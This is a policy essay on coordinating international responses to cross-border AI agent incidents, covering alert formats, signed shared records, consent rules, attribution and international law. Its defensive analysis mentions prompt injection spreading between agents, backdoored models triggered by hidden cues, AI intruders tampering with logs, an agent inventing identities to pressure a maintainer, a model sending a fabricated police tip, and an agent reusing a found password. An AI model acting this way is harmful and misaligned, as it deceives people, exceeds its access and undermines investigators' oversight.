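The first message should fit on one screen and take less than half an hour to write. In the earlier example, a price-monitoring agent that a Brazilian retailer runs on Irish servers overwhelms a Japanese firm's online service. Japan's responder knows only what the firm can see.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and level | JP-0417, version 1. Action alert for Ireland, information alert for all others |
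| What is seen | An online service receives 40 times its usual traffic and fails for customers. Stolen credentials: unknown |
| Where | Tokyo. The traffic comes from four addresses at a cloud host in Ireland |
| Since when | 02:10 UTC, give or take 10 minutes; continuing |
| Confidence | Real incident: over 95%. AI agent involved: 50–80%. Other countries affected: 5–20% |
| What is asked | Ireland: have the host copy the machines' disks and memory, then pause them, by 04:00 UTC. Others: check logs for the four addresses and reply yes or no |
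| Handling limits | For national responders and the cloud host only |
| Next update | 05:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new |

The field for observations excludes theories about who is to blame. It should accept "unknown" as a valid answer, because readers can easily mistake "we have found no evidence of stolen credentials" for "no credentials were stolen". All times are in UTC, so recipients need not guess the sender's time zone.

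The sender needs to state its confidence as a number because the thresholds for sending alerts are so low. A word like "possible" could mean 0.5%, which justifies only an information alert, or 30%, which justifies waking people up. The sender also needs to rate its confidence in each claim separately. Japan is sure that the service is failing but much less sure that an AI agent is responsible.

A request works best when it says what to do, which person or office should do it, and when. A recipient told only to "please investigate" has to guess what would help. Promising the next update at a set time saves the sender from answering 29 requests for news, and if 05:00 passes without a message, recipients know that something has gone wrong in Tokyo.

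The alert should never contain text or files copied from the incident. Some recipients will use AI assistants to sort or translate their messages, and instructions that spread from agent to agent could spread to those assistants through the alert. The sender can instead give a file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that lets recipients check whether they have the same file without opening it.

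Fixed field numbers and a short list of shared terms would let each country's software display the alert in that country's language. They would also prevent disputes over vocabulary, such as whether to use the term "AI" or "SI".

### Confirmation and proof

An automatic delivery receipt proves only that a computer has the message. OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia arrived at once but went unread for a day and a half. A useful confirmation comes from a person, who gives their name and the alert's number and restates the request in their own words.

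If no confirmation comes within 15 minutes, the sender phones the responder. If nobody answers, the sender tries the second contact and then the regional relays. This will be routine, because if one office in ten misses the first message, the sender of an alert to 29 responders will have to follow up with about three of them.

Some governments may hesitate to confirm an alert for fear that it will look like an admission. In 2021, a UN group of experts from 25 governments agreed that a state should acknowledge a notice about harmful activity coming from its territory, and that acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with its contents. Every confirmation sent under the protocol can include that disclaimer.

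The recipient must also be able to verify the alert, because a convincing forgery could trick a provider into cutting off a hospital. Responders should expect forged alerts, since in 2026 an agent invented identities to pressure a software maintainer and another model sent a fabricated tip to the police.

Digital signatures let responders check who sent an alert and whether anyone has changed it. Each responder keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to all the others beforehand, preferably in person. To sign an alert, the sender's software calculates a fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key. The recipient's software uses the public key to check the result. If anyone has changed a single character or used another key, the check fails. The signature stays with the alert when a relay passes it on, so the relay can't alter it unnoticed, and a recipient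 who gets five copies by five routes can tell that they are one alert rather than five independent reports.

A signed alert can still be false, or signed with a stolen key. Somebody can also resend an old, genuine alert, but the number and time in the message expose the repeat. For an action alert, the recipient should also call back on a phone number it already has on file, never one taken from the message, and ask for a code word agreed in advance, because software can now imitate a colleague's voice.

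### An incident record that every responder holds

After the first alert, messages arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. Giving each responder a full copy of the incident record is safer than leaving the only copy with the convenor. With only one copy, everyone would lose the record if the convenor's systems failed, and rival governments would have to trust the convenor not to edit it.

Every entry in the record has an author, a number, a time and a signature. It also lists the fingerprints of the latest entries that its author had seen when writing it. In the example, the record might begin like this:

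| Entry | Written (UTC) | Content | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan 1 | 02:50 | The first alert | Nothing |
| Brazil 1 | 03:40 | The retailer says it stopped its agent at 03:30 | Japan 1 |
| Ireland 1 | 03:50 | The host copied the machines and paused them at 03:45 | Japan 1 |
| Japan 2 | 04:10 | The traffic ended at 03:45. Correction: it began at 01:40, not 02:10 | Brazil 1, Ireland 1 |

Suppose Brazil receives Japan's second entry before it has Ireland's entry. Japan's entry refers to Ireland's, so Brazil's software requests the missing entry from any responder that has it. The signature shows that the entry came from Ireland.

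Each copy is a set of entries, and two responders merge their copies by adding whatever entries either is missing. Adding entries in a different order, or adding one twice, doesn't change the result. Every responder displays an entry only after the entries it refers to. If several could come next, the one with the earliest time goes first, and entries with the same time go in alphabetical order of country. Once all four entries have arrived, Tokyo, Dublin and Brasília therefore see them in the same order, even if they received them in different orders. Computer scientists call this kind of structure a conflict-free replicated data type, and Marc Shapiro and colleagues set out the general theory in 2011.

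Nobody edits or deletes an entry. Japan's correction appears beside the original and links to it, and if two responders contradict each other, both entries stay visible. This can reveal problems that could be hidden if the latest entry replaced earlier ones. For example, the retailer says it stopped its agent at 03:30, yet the traffic continued until Ireland paused the machines 15 minutes later. Either the retailer's command did not work or a second agent was running, and somebody should find out which before the machines restart.

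During a busy hour, the responders' copies of the record will often hold different entries. To check, the convenor can begin each call by reading out a fingerprint of its whole copy. Any responder with a different fingerprint is missing an entry or has one the convenor lacks.

The signatures also make it risky for a responder to tell different countries different things. If it signs one "entry 5" for its allies and another for its rivals, an ally and a rival that compare copies will have proof that it did so. Neither the signatures nor the comparison will show which version is true, or expose a responder that tells everyone the same lie.

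Entries are permanent, so they must not contain customers' data or working credentials. An entry can include a log file's fingerprint while the file itself stays with its owner, who can still delete it if the law requires.

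## How responders decide and divide the work without a commander

A shared record shows every responder what the others have seen and done, but somebody still has to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent holds two stolen credentials, one from a company in Japan and one from a company in Brazil, and can use either to get a replacement for the other. Revoking only one would achieve little and might alert whoever controls the agent, so each country would rather wait than act alone.

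Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Jim Gray made it famous in 1978 with a story about two generals who can win only if they attack together. Here, Tokyo sends Brasília a message proposing that both revoke at noon. The message might get lost, so Tokyo won't act until Brasília confirms. But the confirmation might get lost too, and Brasília would then act alone, so Brasília waits for Tokyo to confirm that it arrived.

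No finite number of messages makes both sides certain. If some exchange did work, there would be a shortest one. Its last message might get lost, and the sender couldn't tell whether it arrived, so the sender would have to act either way. Because the two sides must act together, the recipient would also have to act even if the message never came. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

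In practice, responders can usually act without certainty. If the Tokyo team commits to revoking at noon whatever reply it gets, and sends the message by three independent routes that each fail 10% of the time, the Brasília team will miss it about once in a thousand attempts.

Unreliable participants are harder to handle than unreliable messages. Suppose Ireland tells Japan that it will pause some machines and tells Brazil that it won't. When Japan and Brazil compare what they heard, Japan can't tell whether Ireland lied to Brazil or Brazil is lying about Ireland. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named this the Byzantine generals problem in 1982. They showed that without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may fail or lie. Four responders can therefore tolerate one unreliable member, and thirty can tolerate nine.

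A group that decides by vote needs at least seven responders to tolerate two that may lie or never answer. Because two may never answer, a group of seven can't wait for more than five votes. Any two sets of five voters out of seven share at least three members. At most two of those are liars, so at least one is honest and will not vote for contradictory decisions. With six responders, the group could wait for only four votes, and two sets of four might share only the two liars.

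Signatures, which the incident record already uses, would expose Ireland's contradiction. Lamport and his colleagues showed that with signatures, honest members can agree however many others lie, as long as messages arrive within a known time. If nobody can say how long messages will take, which seems more likely on a night when the usual email system is down, the group needs 3f + 1 members again, even with signatures.

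Even if governments agreed completely, none would be obliged to do what it agreed to, so a protocol between states should depend on agreement as little as possible.

### Which measures need agreement

Before taking a measure, a responder can ask whether the measure acts on anything under another state's authority and whether it has effects abroad. The answers determine whether the responder can act alone, must give notice or needs consent.

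| What the responder needs | Examples | What happens if messages fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's agreement: the effects stay at home, and the measure helps even if no other country acts | Blocking traffic into its own networks, revoking credentials that its own agencies issued, saving logs | The country still protects itself |
| Notice: the responder has the legal power, but others will feel the effects | Having a provider at home pause a model worldwide, taking down machines that foreign customers use, lifting a measure that others rely on | Others may lose a service or evidence without warning |
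| Consent: the measure acts on systems or accounts under another state's authority | Deleting files on foreign machines, taking over a foreign account to watch the agent | The responder must not act |

A responder acting alone doesn't need to solve either of the theorists' problems. When it gives notice, its messages have to arrive, but nobody has to agree with them. Where consent is needed, it involves only the states whose systems the measure affects, so two governments can settle it without waiting for the other 28.

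One responder can sometimes end an international incident without anyone else's agreement. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House recounts that an independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name.

The permission a measure needs can depend on how far it reaches. At a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to models urgently, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Barbados could block a model on its own networks without asking anyone, but to switch it off for everybody, the provider or its government would have to act, and users elsewhere would have to be notified.

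Even domestic measures belong in the incident record afterwards, because a country that protects only itself can leave its neighbour worse off.

### A convenor, a successor and a list of tasks

If responders had to choose a convenor during the incident, they would waste the first hour, and rivals might argue for days. A simple rule would be that whoever sends the first action alert convenes. That responder knows the most at the start but is probably also the busiest, so after eight hours the job could pass to the next country on a list the responders draw up each year. The list would skip any country that hosts the suspected agent or its provider. In the price-monitoring example, Japan would convene first, and the list would skip Brazil, Ireland and the United States.

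A government might send an alert just to become convenor, but it would gain little from the role. A convenor could still leave a rival off a call or deliberately delay the call, so any responder needs the right to request a call and add participants.

The next country on the list also takes over if the convenor misses a promised update and nobody answers the phone within 15 minutes. But the convenor may still be working and have only lost its connection, in which case two responders will believe they are the convenor. Engineers who build fault-tolerant databases handle this by numbering each leader's term. Every handover raises the number, and everybody follows the leader with the highest number they have seen. When Japan reconnects and finds that term 2 has begun, it steps down. Until then, the worst likely result is two invitations to the same call, because neither convenor can give orders.

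To divide the work, the convenor keeps a list of open tasks, each with a deadline and, once claimed, one named responder. Many tasks have an obvious owner, since only Ireland can deal with the Irish host and only Brazil can require anything of the retailer. Volunteers take the rest, such as analysing the agent's files or counting new cases. Unclaimed tasks stay at the top of the list, where everyone can see them. A second responder checks any task where one mistake could undo everybody else's work.

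### Plans exchanged before the incident

Responders will decide faster if they already know what the others intend. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. Each plan would name the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority would keep the registry, compare the plans and point out gaps and overlaps.

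AI companies already publish some of their own thresholds, but Mengesha objects that these mostly govern what happens inside one company. Besides publishing a threshold, a company needs to show others how it would get from a warning to a decision. He cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When players don't know how much is enough, they contribute far less, even if they would prefer to cooperate.

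No public authority could run the registry between states, but responders could exchange plans. Ireland's might read: "If an action alert names machines in Ireland, and the host confirms that no emergency service depends on them, we will have them copied and paused within two hours. The pause will last at most 24 hours." Japan would then have Ireland's consent before asking. It would still need to know that the alert arrived, but it would not need to discuss what Ireland will do.

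Comparing plans also lets responders find and settle conflicts before an incident, when they have time to discuss them. For example, Brazil may plan to keep a hijacked agent running for a few hours to see who controls it, while Ireland plans to pause the machines running it immediately.

Mengesha expects resistance because companies gain from keeping their intentions vague. A written trigger limits what managers can do under competitive pressure, and a badly set one damages its owner's credibility. Plans also go stale unless somebody pays to maintain them. He suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to public contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act on their own trigger. Governments are unlikely to post bonds with one another, so plans between states would depend mostly on reputation. An attacker who read the plans could also learn how to stay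 just below each threshold, so the registry could publish its scenarios but share the responses only with those who need them.

The proposal is based on analogies with nuclear safety and public health, not on a trial. It seems most useful for common, simple situations, such as a request to save logs, and much less useful for incidents nobody foresaw.

### Objections, expiry dates and conflicting measures

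Requiring unanimity can block a decision even when nobody disagrees, because some responders may not answer in time. If each of 29 responders independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that all of them do is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. An alternative is to let a proposal go ahead unless somebody objects by a deadline. When the pandemic kept the UN General Assembly from meeting in 2020, it adopted draft decisions if no member objected within 72 hours.

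An agent incident needs a much shorter time limit. If cases double every six hours, waiting one hour increases them by 12% and waiting four hours by 59%. An hour seems reasonable for most measures that need notice. The hour should start only when the most affected countries have confirmed receiving the notice, because a lost message would otherwise look like approval.

Whoever objects to an action has to state the harm it would cause and suggest an alternative, for example "this will cut off two hospitals; exempt these accounts". An objection extends the discussion by one hour. After that, the responder with legal power over the system decides and records its reasons. A permanent veto would bring back the need for unanimity, and responders can't take away a power that a state already has under its own law.

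A state's silence can never count as consent to a measure on its systems. A government that found foreign officials inside its networks would not accept a missed deadline as justification.

Every measure also needs an expiry date, so that a block imposed in a hurry doesn't stay in place for months because nobody remembers who ordered it. A responder could set a pause for 24 hours and renew it with a line explaining why. A cautious official would find it easier to agree to a one-day pause than an open-ended one. But a measure could lapse by accident while the incident is still spreading, so the record should warn everyone a few hours before it expires. The end of a pause should trigger the checks for a restart instead of switching the agent back on automatically.

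Some measures will still conflict. If one endangers lives, responders should choose the other. Otherwise the state where the system is located decides, because only it can lawfully act there. When two states both have authority, say one over the provider and the other over the operator, responders should use the measure that leaves more options open until the next call. For example, copying and pausing the machines preserves the evidence and allows a restart. Deleting them loses the evidence, and leaving them running may let the incident spread.

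Always applying the strictest measure would be simpler and faster, but it would let any one of 30 governments stop a model for everyone, and few states would agree to that.

### What may run without human approval

Even an hour's notice is too slow to stop an agent that does its damage in seconds. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, give the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a chain of failures, which is too fast for any official to approve. They conclude that people must make these decisions earlier, when they design the system and set what it may do alone.

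The proposed "autonomy envelope" lists the actions a defence system may take automatically, such as isolating part of a network or slowing its traffic. It also lists what the system must never touch, including the controls that keep equipment physically safe. Each automatic action ends after a set time unless a person renews it, and the system needs a safe state to fall back on if its sensors fail.

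The system must stop and consult a person when it reaches the "escalation threshold", which happens if an action has lasted too long, its confidence is too low, or the risk or the effect on outsiders is too high. It works with reduced powers until a person answers. Yazdinejad and colleagues also propose that operators notify neighbours whom an automatic action may affect.

This matches the sorting by consent quite well. Measures that need nobody's agreement can run automatically if they are easy to reverse, while anything that reaches abroad needs human approval. The proposal is inconsistent about deception, such as luring an intruder into a fake system, which it lists both as a permitted automatic action and as a trigger for human approval. Human approval is the safer choice because another government could easily misread the deception.

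The harm from waiting for human approval depends on how fast the incident spreads. If a duty officer takes 20 minutes to decide, cases that double every ten minutes will quadruple in that time, while cases that double every six hours will grow by only 4%. That 4% is worth accepting so the officer can check that the target isn't a hospital. Humans are therefore too slow for grids and very fast outbreaks, but usually fast enough for incidents that unfold over hours or days, as the Hugging Face intrusion did.

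Automatic defences can also set each other off. Country A's system might block a surge of traffic from country B. B's system then loses contact with its own servers in A, treats this as an attack and blocks A in return. This cuts the two countries off from each other, possibly with no agent involved. To limit this, a system that automatically blocks another country's traffic should immediately send a signed notice to that country's responder, and the block should expire after perhaps 30 minutes. No system should treat another country's announced block as evidence of an attack.

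The grid case is a simplified scenario, and Yazdinejad and colleagues say that fully autonomous defence is still largely conceptual. It is unknown how well such limits would hold across borders.

### Conficker: a response by consent

The response to Conficker, a worm that spread among Windows computers, began in 2009 and is the closest thing to a full-scale trial of a response without a commander. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how volunteers and companies fought the worm. One research network normally recorded about 3,000 infection attempts an hour. On the evening of 20 November 2008 the number began to rise, and by nine the next morning it had reached 115,000, doubling roughly every three hours.

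Every day, each infected computer looked for new instructions at 250 domain names generated by a formula. Researchers worked out the formula, so defenders could register the names before the worm's author did. The security company FireEye, working with Microsoft, Verisign and others, had tried this in late 2008 against Srizbi, another network of hijacked computers. It worked for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford to register the names and the criminals regained control.

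The defenders against the Conficker worm spread the work and the cost more widely. Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that run domains such as .com and .org worked together in early 2009. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, waived its fees. The group expected trouble getting China to cooperate, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. By 12 February the group had registered every domain name the worm would use for the next ten days.

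The author responded with a version that would use 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to reach all the national registries. ICANN sent each one a briefing on the threat and what to do about it. Some registries asked for court orders before blocking names that already had owners, a few replied that their law forbade the plan, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority cooperated, and on 1 April the defenders blocked all the names.

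The arrangement resembles the design above. Each registry used a power it already had over its own names, so nobody needed authority over anybody else. T.J. Campana of Microsoft led the group informally, followed by Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar. They steered the group towards consensus and settled disputes but could not give orders.

In March the group overlooked two or three names (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), and more computers picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million. Volunteers with full-time jobs had little time to double-check the lists, and as one member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The mailing list also became too large for making decisions, so in mid-March the group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysis and registering names. By late March the main list had at least 300 people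 on it. Nearly everybody interviewed thought the split was necessary, though the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing. Members later suggested hiring two or three staff to keep track of tasks, which would probably be worth the money for a convenor too.

Registries also could not block updates that infected computers with the newer version passed directly to one another, and the malware's author used this route on 8 April.

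The clean-up went worst, with at least five million computers still infected, and some members called it an absolute failure. A few dozen registries and companies could block the names, but cleaning the machines depended on millions of owners and their internet providers. The group had also set no end date. Nearly all the national registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, and some later said they would stop blocking the newer version's names. An expiry date with a review would have forced the group to discuss an ending sooner, though it would not have relieved participants' fatigue.

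The evidence comes from interviews with 15 members of the group, who also reviewed the draft. Nobody knows what the worm's author intended, so it is unclear whether the group prevented a major attack. Consent was also easier to get than it would be in many agent incidents. Blocking a meaningless domain name rarely hurts anyone, and the group quickly restored the few legitimate sites it took down by mistake. Pausing a popular model would interrupt thousands of businesses, which would soon complain to their governments.

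### Grok: each country on its own

In December 2025, xAI's Grok began producing large numbers of sexualised deepfakes, including images of children. The case shows what happens when many countries deal with the same provider separately, though it was not strictly an agent incident because Grok was acting as a chatbot.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* lists government responses to Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images, India demanded compliance reports, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

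Governments reacted, many within days, but each made its own demand on its own timetable, and xAI responded by blocking the images only in places where they were illegal. This barely protects the victims, because somebody in a country without the block can still make and share a fake picture of a woman in Jakarta.

In principle the Grok case was simple to contain, because one company, xAI, could have stopped the images everywhere. A convenor could have combined a dozen demands into one, with a common deadline and description of what had to stop. Governments that had already banned Grok could have agreed to lift their bans only when xAI changed the model for everyone, which would have given xAI a commercial reason to do more than the minimum.

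Just Security blames missing infrastructure more than a lack of political will. This is only partly convincing, because although a joint demand would have been stronger, it would not have changed the law in countries that permitted some of the images, and xAI might still have refused. The article proposes that each state accept a minimum duty to respond that every participant could meet under its existing law, which would at least guarantee that a warning from Indonesia gets an answer.

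### The case for a central authority

A central authority might have helped in both cases. Someone with the power to assign tasks might have made sure that a second person checked the Conficker lists, and an international regulator might have ordered xAI to stop the images everywhere. Chatham House partly credits concentrated authority for the fast response to the 2008 financial crisis, because emergency powers let central banks and finance ministries bypass the usual vetoes. During COVID-19, by contrast, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and governments acted separately.

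At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could react quickly to new developments. A Just Security article supports the idea but argues for first creating a rapid-response network of national AI institutes, including China's. Members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours of a harm crossing a border. One reason for starting with the network is how long the IAEA took to set up. Its statute took effect in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953. The article puts the delay at a decade, but even the shorter period is long given how fast AI changes.

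The IAEA is also a weaker precedent for command than it seems. It passes on warnings and arranges help after a nuclear accident, but under the 1986 convention on assistance, the state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory.

By contrast, Tomer Simon argues in *The Crowd in the Machine* that a cyber-attack on a state is a kind of disaster beyond a certain scale, and that the response needs a designated coordinating authority instead of scattered responsibilities. This is persuasive within one country, where a government can appoint such an authority and make others follow it. For AI incidents that involve several companies and countries, Simon calls for a procedure that the participants build by consensus, as Israeli and Jordanian responders did for earthquakes. His position is therefore closer to favoring a convenor with agreed rules than the word "authority" suggests.

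UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most prominent recent call for a multilateral framework on AI risks on 23 November 2026, at the close of the Barbados summit. He asked states to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said that protections are fragmented and that governments are too often "playing catch-up" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The framework would cover common safety measures, testing, transparency and the evaluation of the most advanced models. The reports of his proposal describe no power for a UN body to direct an emergency response. He also wants to strengthen national approaches without assuming that one model fits all (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).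 Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the proposal.

Unequal capacity is a better argument for a central body than speed. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites a UN official as saying that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six. A protocol between equals is of little use to a state with nobody to respond. A small international secretariat could lend such states staff, store everyone's plans and call responders together when no national responder is able or trusted to do so. None of this requires the power to give orders. A secretariat might also avoid a repeat of what followed the 2008 financial crisis, when, according to Chatham House, poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules, although the crisis had hit them too.

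A commander would be most valuable when an incident is spreading fast and one state refuses to stop a provider or host that every other state wants stopped. Under the design above, the other states could only apply pressure and take whatever measures they can at home. But a central authority could overrule the state only if that state had accepted its power beforehand. The United States and China host the most advanced models, so they would give up the most by accepting such an authority. Neither signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November 2026, although that declaration gives nobody the power to overrule a state.

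## Acting before it is known who or what is responsible

When a government refuses to stop an agent on its territory, other governments will soon suspect that it is behind the agent. They may be right, but whether the government is responsible is usually the last thing anyone can establish about an incident, and responders can take most of the steps needed to stop the agent without knowing. The word "attribution" covers at least five questions.

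| Question | Answer in the price-monitoring example | Who can usually find out | What needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which account, address or agent is acting? | Software at four addresses at an Irish cloud host | Affected party and cloud host | Blocking traffic, revoking credentials, suspending an account, pausing machines |
| Which model drives it? | An American company's model | Operator and provider | Pausing a model, warning its other users |
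| Who operates it? | A retailer in Brazil | Host and provider, from customer records | Asking the operator to stop it; claims for damages |
| Did anyone tell it to do this? | No, the retailer misconfigured it | Operator and provider, from complete logs | Prosecution for a deliberate attack |
| Does a state answer for it? | No | Governments, and sometimes courts | Countermeasures and sanctions against a state |

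Identifying the account and the model is part of technical attribution, while the questions about orders and states are part of responsibility attribution. The operator's name matters for both, because a responder needs it to know whom to call and a court needs it to decide who pays.

The two kinds of attribution can be years apart. The researcher who stopped WannaCry in May 2017 did not need to know who had released it. The EU did not impose its first cyber sanctions until July 2020, when it sanctioned six people and three entities linked to WannaCry and other operations (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021, *The Plea of Necessity*).

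Confidence also falls further down the list. If an investigator is 90% sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The investigator can still suspend the account, because that depends only on the first answer, but 59% is a poor basis for accusing a government. Investigators don't always get the answers in this order, though. Before anyone has found the account, an intelligence agency with a source in a foreign ministry might learn that a state ordered the operation.

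### Telling a disobedient agent from a hijacked one

In the first hours, the hardest of these questions is often whether anyone instructed the agent. The affected party sees the same requests and damage either way. The provider can read what the agent read, but the instruction may have come from a web page that the agent opened six hours earlier and somebody has since changed. If an attacker trained the model to misbehave on a hidden cue, the logs may contain no suspicious instruction. The US practices exclude both cases from their definition of a control incident, according to National Law Review, so a company may need days to learn whether it has had one.

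Skill and teamwork in an intrusion used to suggest a well-funded human group, but they no longer do. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks such as finding exposed credentials and moving through the infrastructure. An investigator who saw only that activity could reasonably have suspected a state.

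The evidence may also be unreliable. Legal 500 warns that AI-assisted intruders can tamper with the traces investigators rely on. The US practices therefore call for tamper-resistant logs and human verification of key facts. They also recommend cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation, presumably because a related model could share its faults. Companies should keep the model's weights and records of actions that the controls rejected, since those records can show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked.

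Sometimes both explanations are partly true. Suppose a prankster's web page tells the retailer's agent to check prices every second, the Japanese site blocks it, and the agent gets back in with a password it found. The prankster instructed the price checks, but nobody told the agent to use the password. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, by contrast, people directed the whole operation but split it into tasks that looked innocent, as Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe. An analyst who read only one session might have seen nothing wrong.

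Legal 500 treats attacks by people using AI and incidents caused by rogue AI as separate scenarios, each with its own steps. That suits lawyers who arrive later, but a duty officer at the start of an incident doesn't know which steps to follow. In both scenarios, the first steps should be to save the evidence, stop the agent and revoke its credentials. Whether a person or the AI caused the incident matters more for the later steps.

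| Possible explanation | What may happen after the first agent stops | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond its instructions | Agents with the same model and a similar task do it too | The provider checks similar agents |
| An outsider planted instructions | The next agent to read them does the same | Responders find and quarantine the source |
| The operator ordered it | The operator opens another account | The provider watches for the customer's return; police investigate |

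If responders can't tell which explanation is right, they should take all three next steps where they can. Checking similar agents wastes some effort if the operator turns out to be a criminal, but it does little harm.

### Incidents with no single cause

Sometimes there is no culprit. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without anyone coordinating them.

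In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same book about flies. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, to be slightly cheaper, and the other charged about 1.2706 times the first seller's price. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that each daily round multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27, so they doubled roughly every three days. The book's price eventually passed $23 million. Neither rule is absurd by itself, and a price cap on either seller would have stopped the rise.

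Responders can treat interacting agents the same way. If two agents in different countries are provoking each other, pausing either one breaks the loop, so it makes sense to pause the one whose absence does less harm. Governments may resist this because the country whose agent goes offline looks guilty. The incident record should therefore state that a pause implies no fault. Before a restart, the companies also need to test the agents together, since each may behave well alone.

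Financial markets already have safeguards that halt trading before anyone knows who or what caused a disruption. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and US shares briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. A futures exchange's automatic safeguard halted trading in one important contract for five seconds, and the contract's price steadied soon afterwards. US authorities took five years to charge a trader in London with contributing to the crash, and researchers still dispute how much he contributed.

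### What international law allows

A responder that acts at home, or with the consent of the state concerned, seldom needs special justification under international law. The legal difficulty arises when a state wants to act on machines in another state without permission. The main legal text on this question is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but Arimatsu and Schmitt consider them a generally reliable statement of customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding.

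A **countermeasure** is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act. Chatham House (2024) stresses that a countermeasure must aim at compliance, not punishment. A state may use one only if the target state has broken an international obligation. This rules out countermeasures in the price-monitoring case, because neither the Brazilian retailer nor the Irish host is acting for its government. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that misjudges the facts acts at its own risk and may itself have broken the law.

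Countermeasures must also be roughly proportionate to the injury. Arimatsu and Schmitt point out that a state able to end an operation may still have no right to do so, because its response would cause far more harm than the state is suffering. A state also may not take countermeasures in anticipation of a breach.

The analysis is less clear if the operator belongs to a government, as AISI does. Under the articles, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders. It is unsettled whether the state is also responsible when an official's AI agent goes beyond its limits.

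The plea of **necessity** does not depend on who caused the harm. Arimatsu and Schmitt call it "agnostic as to the source of the harm", which makes it the most relevant rule when nobody knows who is responsible. Its conditions are strict. Suppose the agent on the Irish machines were overwhelming Japan's ambulance dispatch system instead of an online shop, and Japan's responder could shut those machines down remotely. Japan would have to meet all of these conditions:

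- **An essential interest is at stake.** Ambulance dispatch should qualify, and an ordinary online shop should not. The Netherlands names electricity, water and banking as examples. A government can't settle the matter just by labelling a system "critical infrastructure".
- **The peril is grave and imminent.** The experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an academic study of international law in cyberspace, had in mind a threat that would destroy the interest or leave it largely unable to function. The harm may already have begun.
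- **There is no other way.** If Japan can block the four addresses, or Ireland is willing and able to pause the machines, the plea fails. Cost and inconvenience are no excuse.
- **The action does not seriously impair another state's essential interest.** If an important Irish hospital system depends on the same machines, Japan may not shut them down, even if its own danger is far greater.
- **Japan did not contribute to the situation**, and the obligation it would break does not itself exclude the plea.

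Necessity will therefore rarely excuse an intrusion, as Sweden said in its 2022 statement on cyber operations. It might apply if blocking had failed and Dublin could not or would not act. The incident record would then help Japan show that it had asked first and how long it had waited. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state must accept another country's offer of help if that help would be lawful and effective, while a minority thought the state need consider only what it could do itself. The experts also disagreed on whether necessity could ever justify the use of force.

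**Due diligence** applies to the state the harm comes from. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights. Under the Tallinn Manual, a state should take all feasible measures against cyber operations from its territory that have serious adverse consequences for others, but those measures don't have to succeed.

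Because of the word "knowingly", an alert has legal weight. Ireland may not know that anything is wrong until Japan's message arrives, but after that it can hardly claim ignorance. If Ireland could easily have stopped a seriously harmful agent and did nothing, Ireland itself may have broken the law, and Japan could then consider countermeasures against it.

### Where governments disagree about the rules

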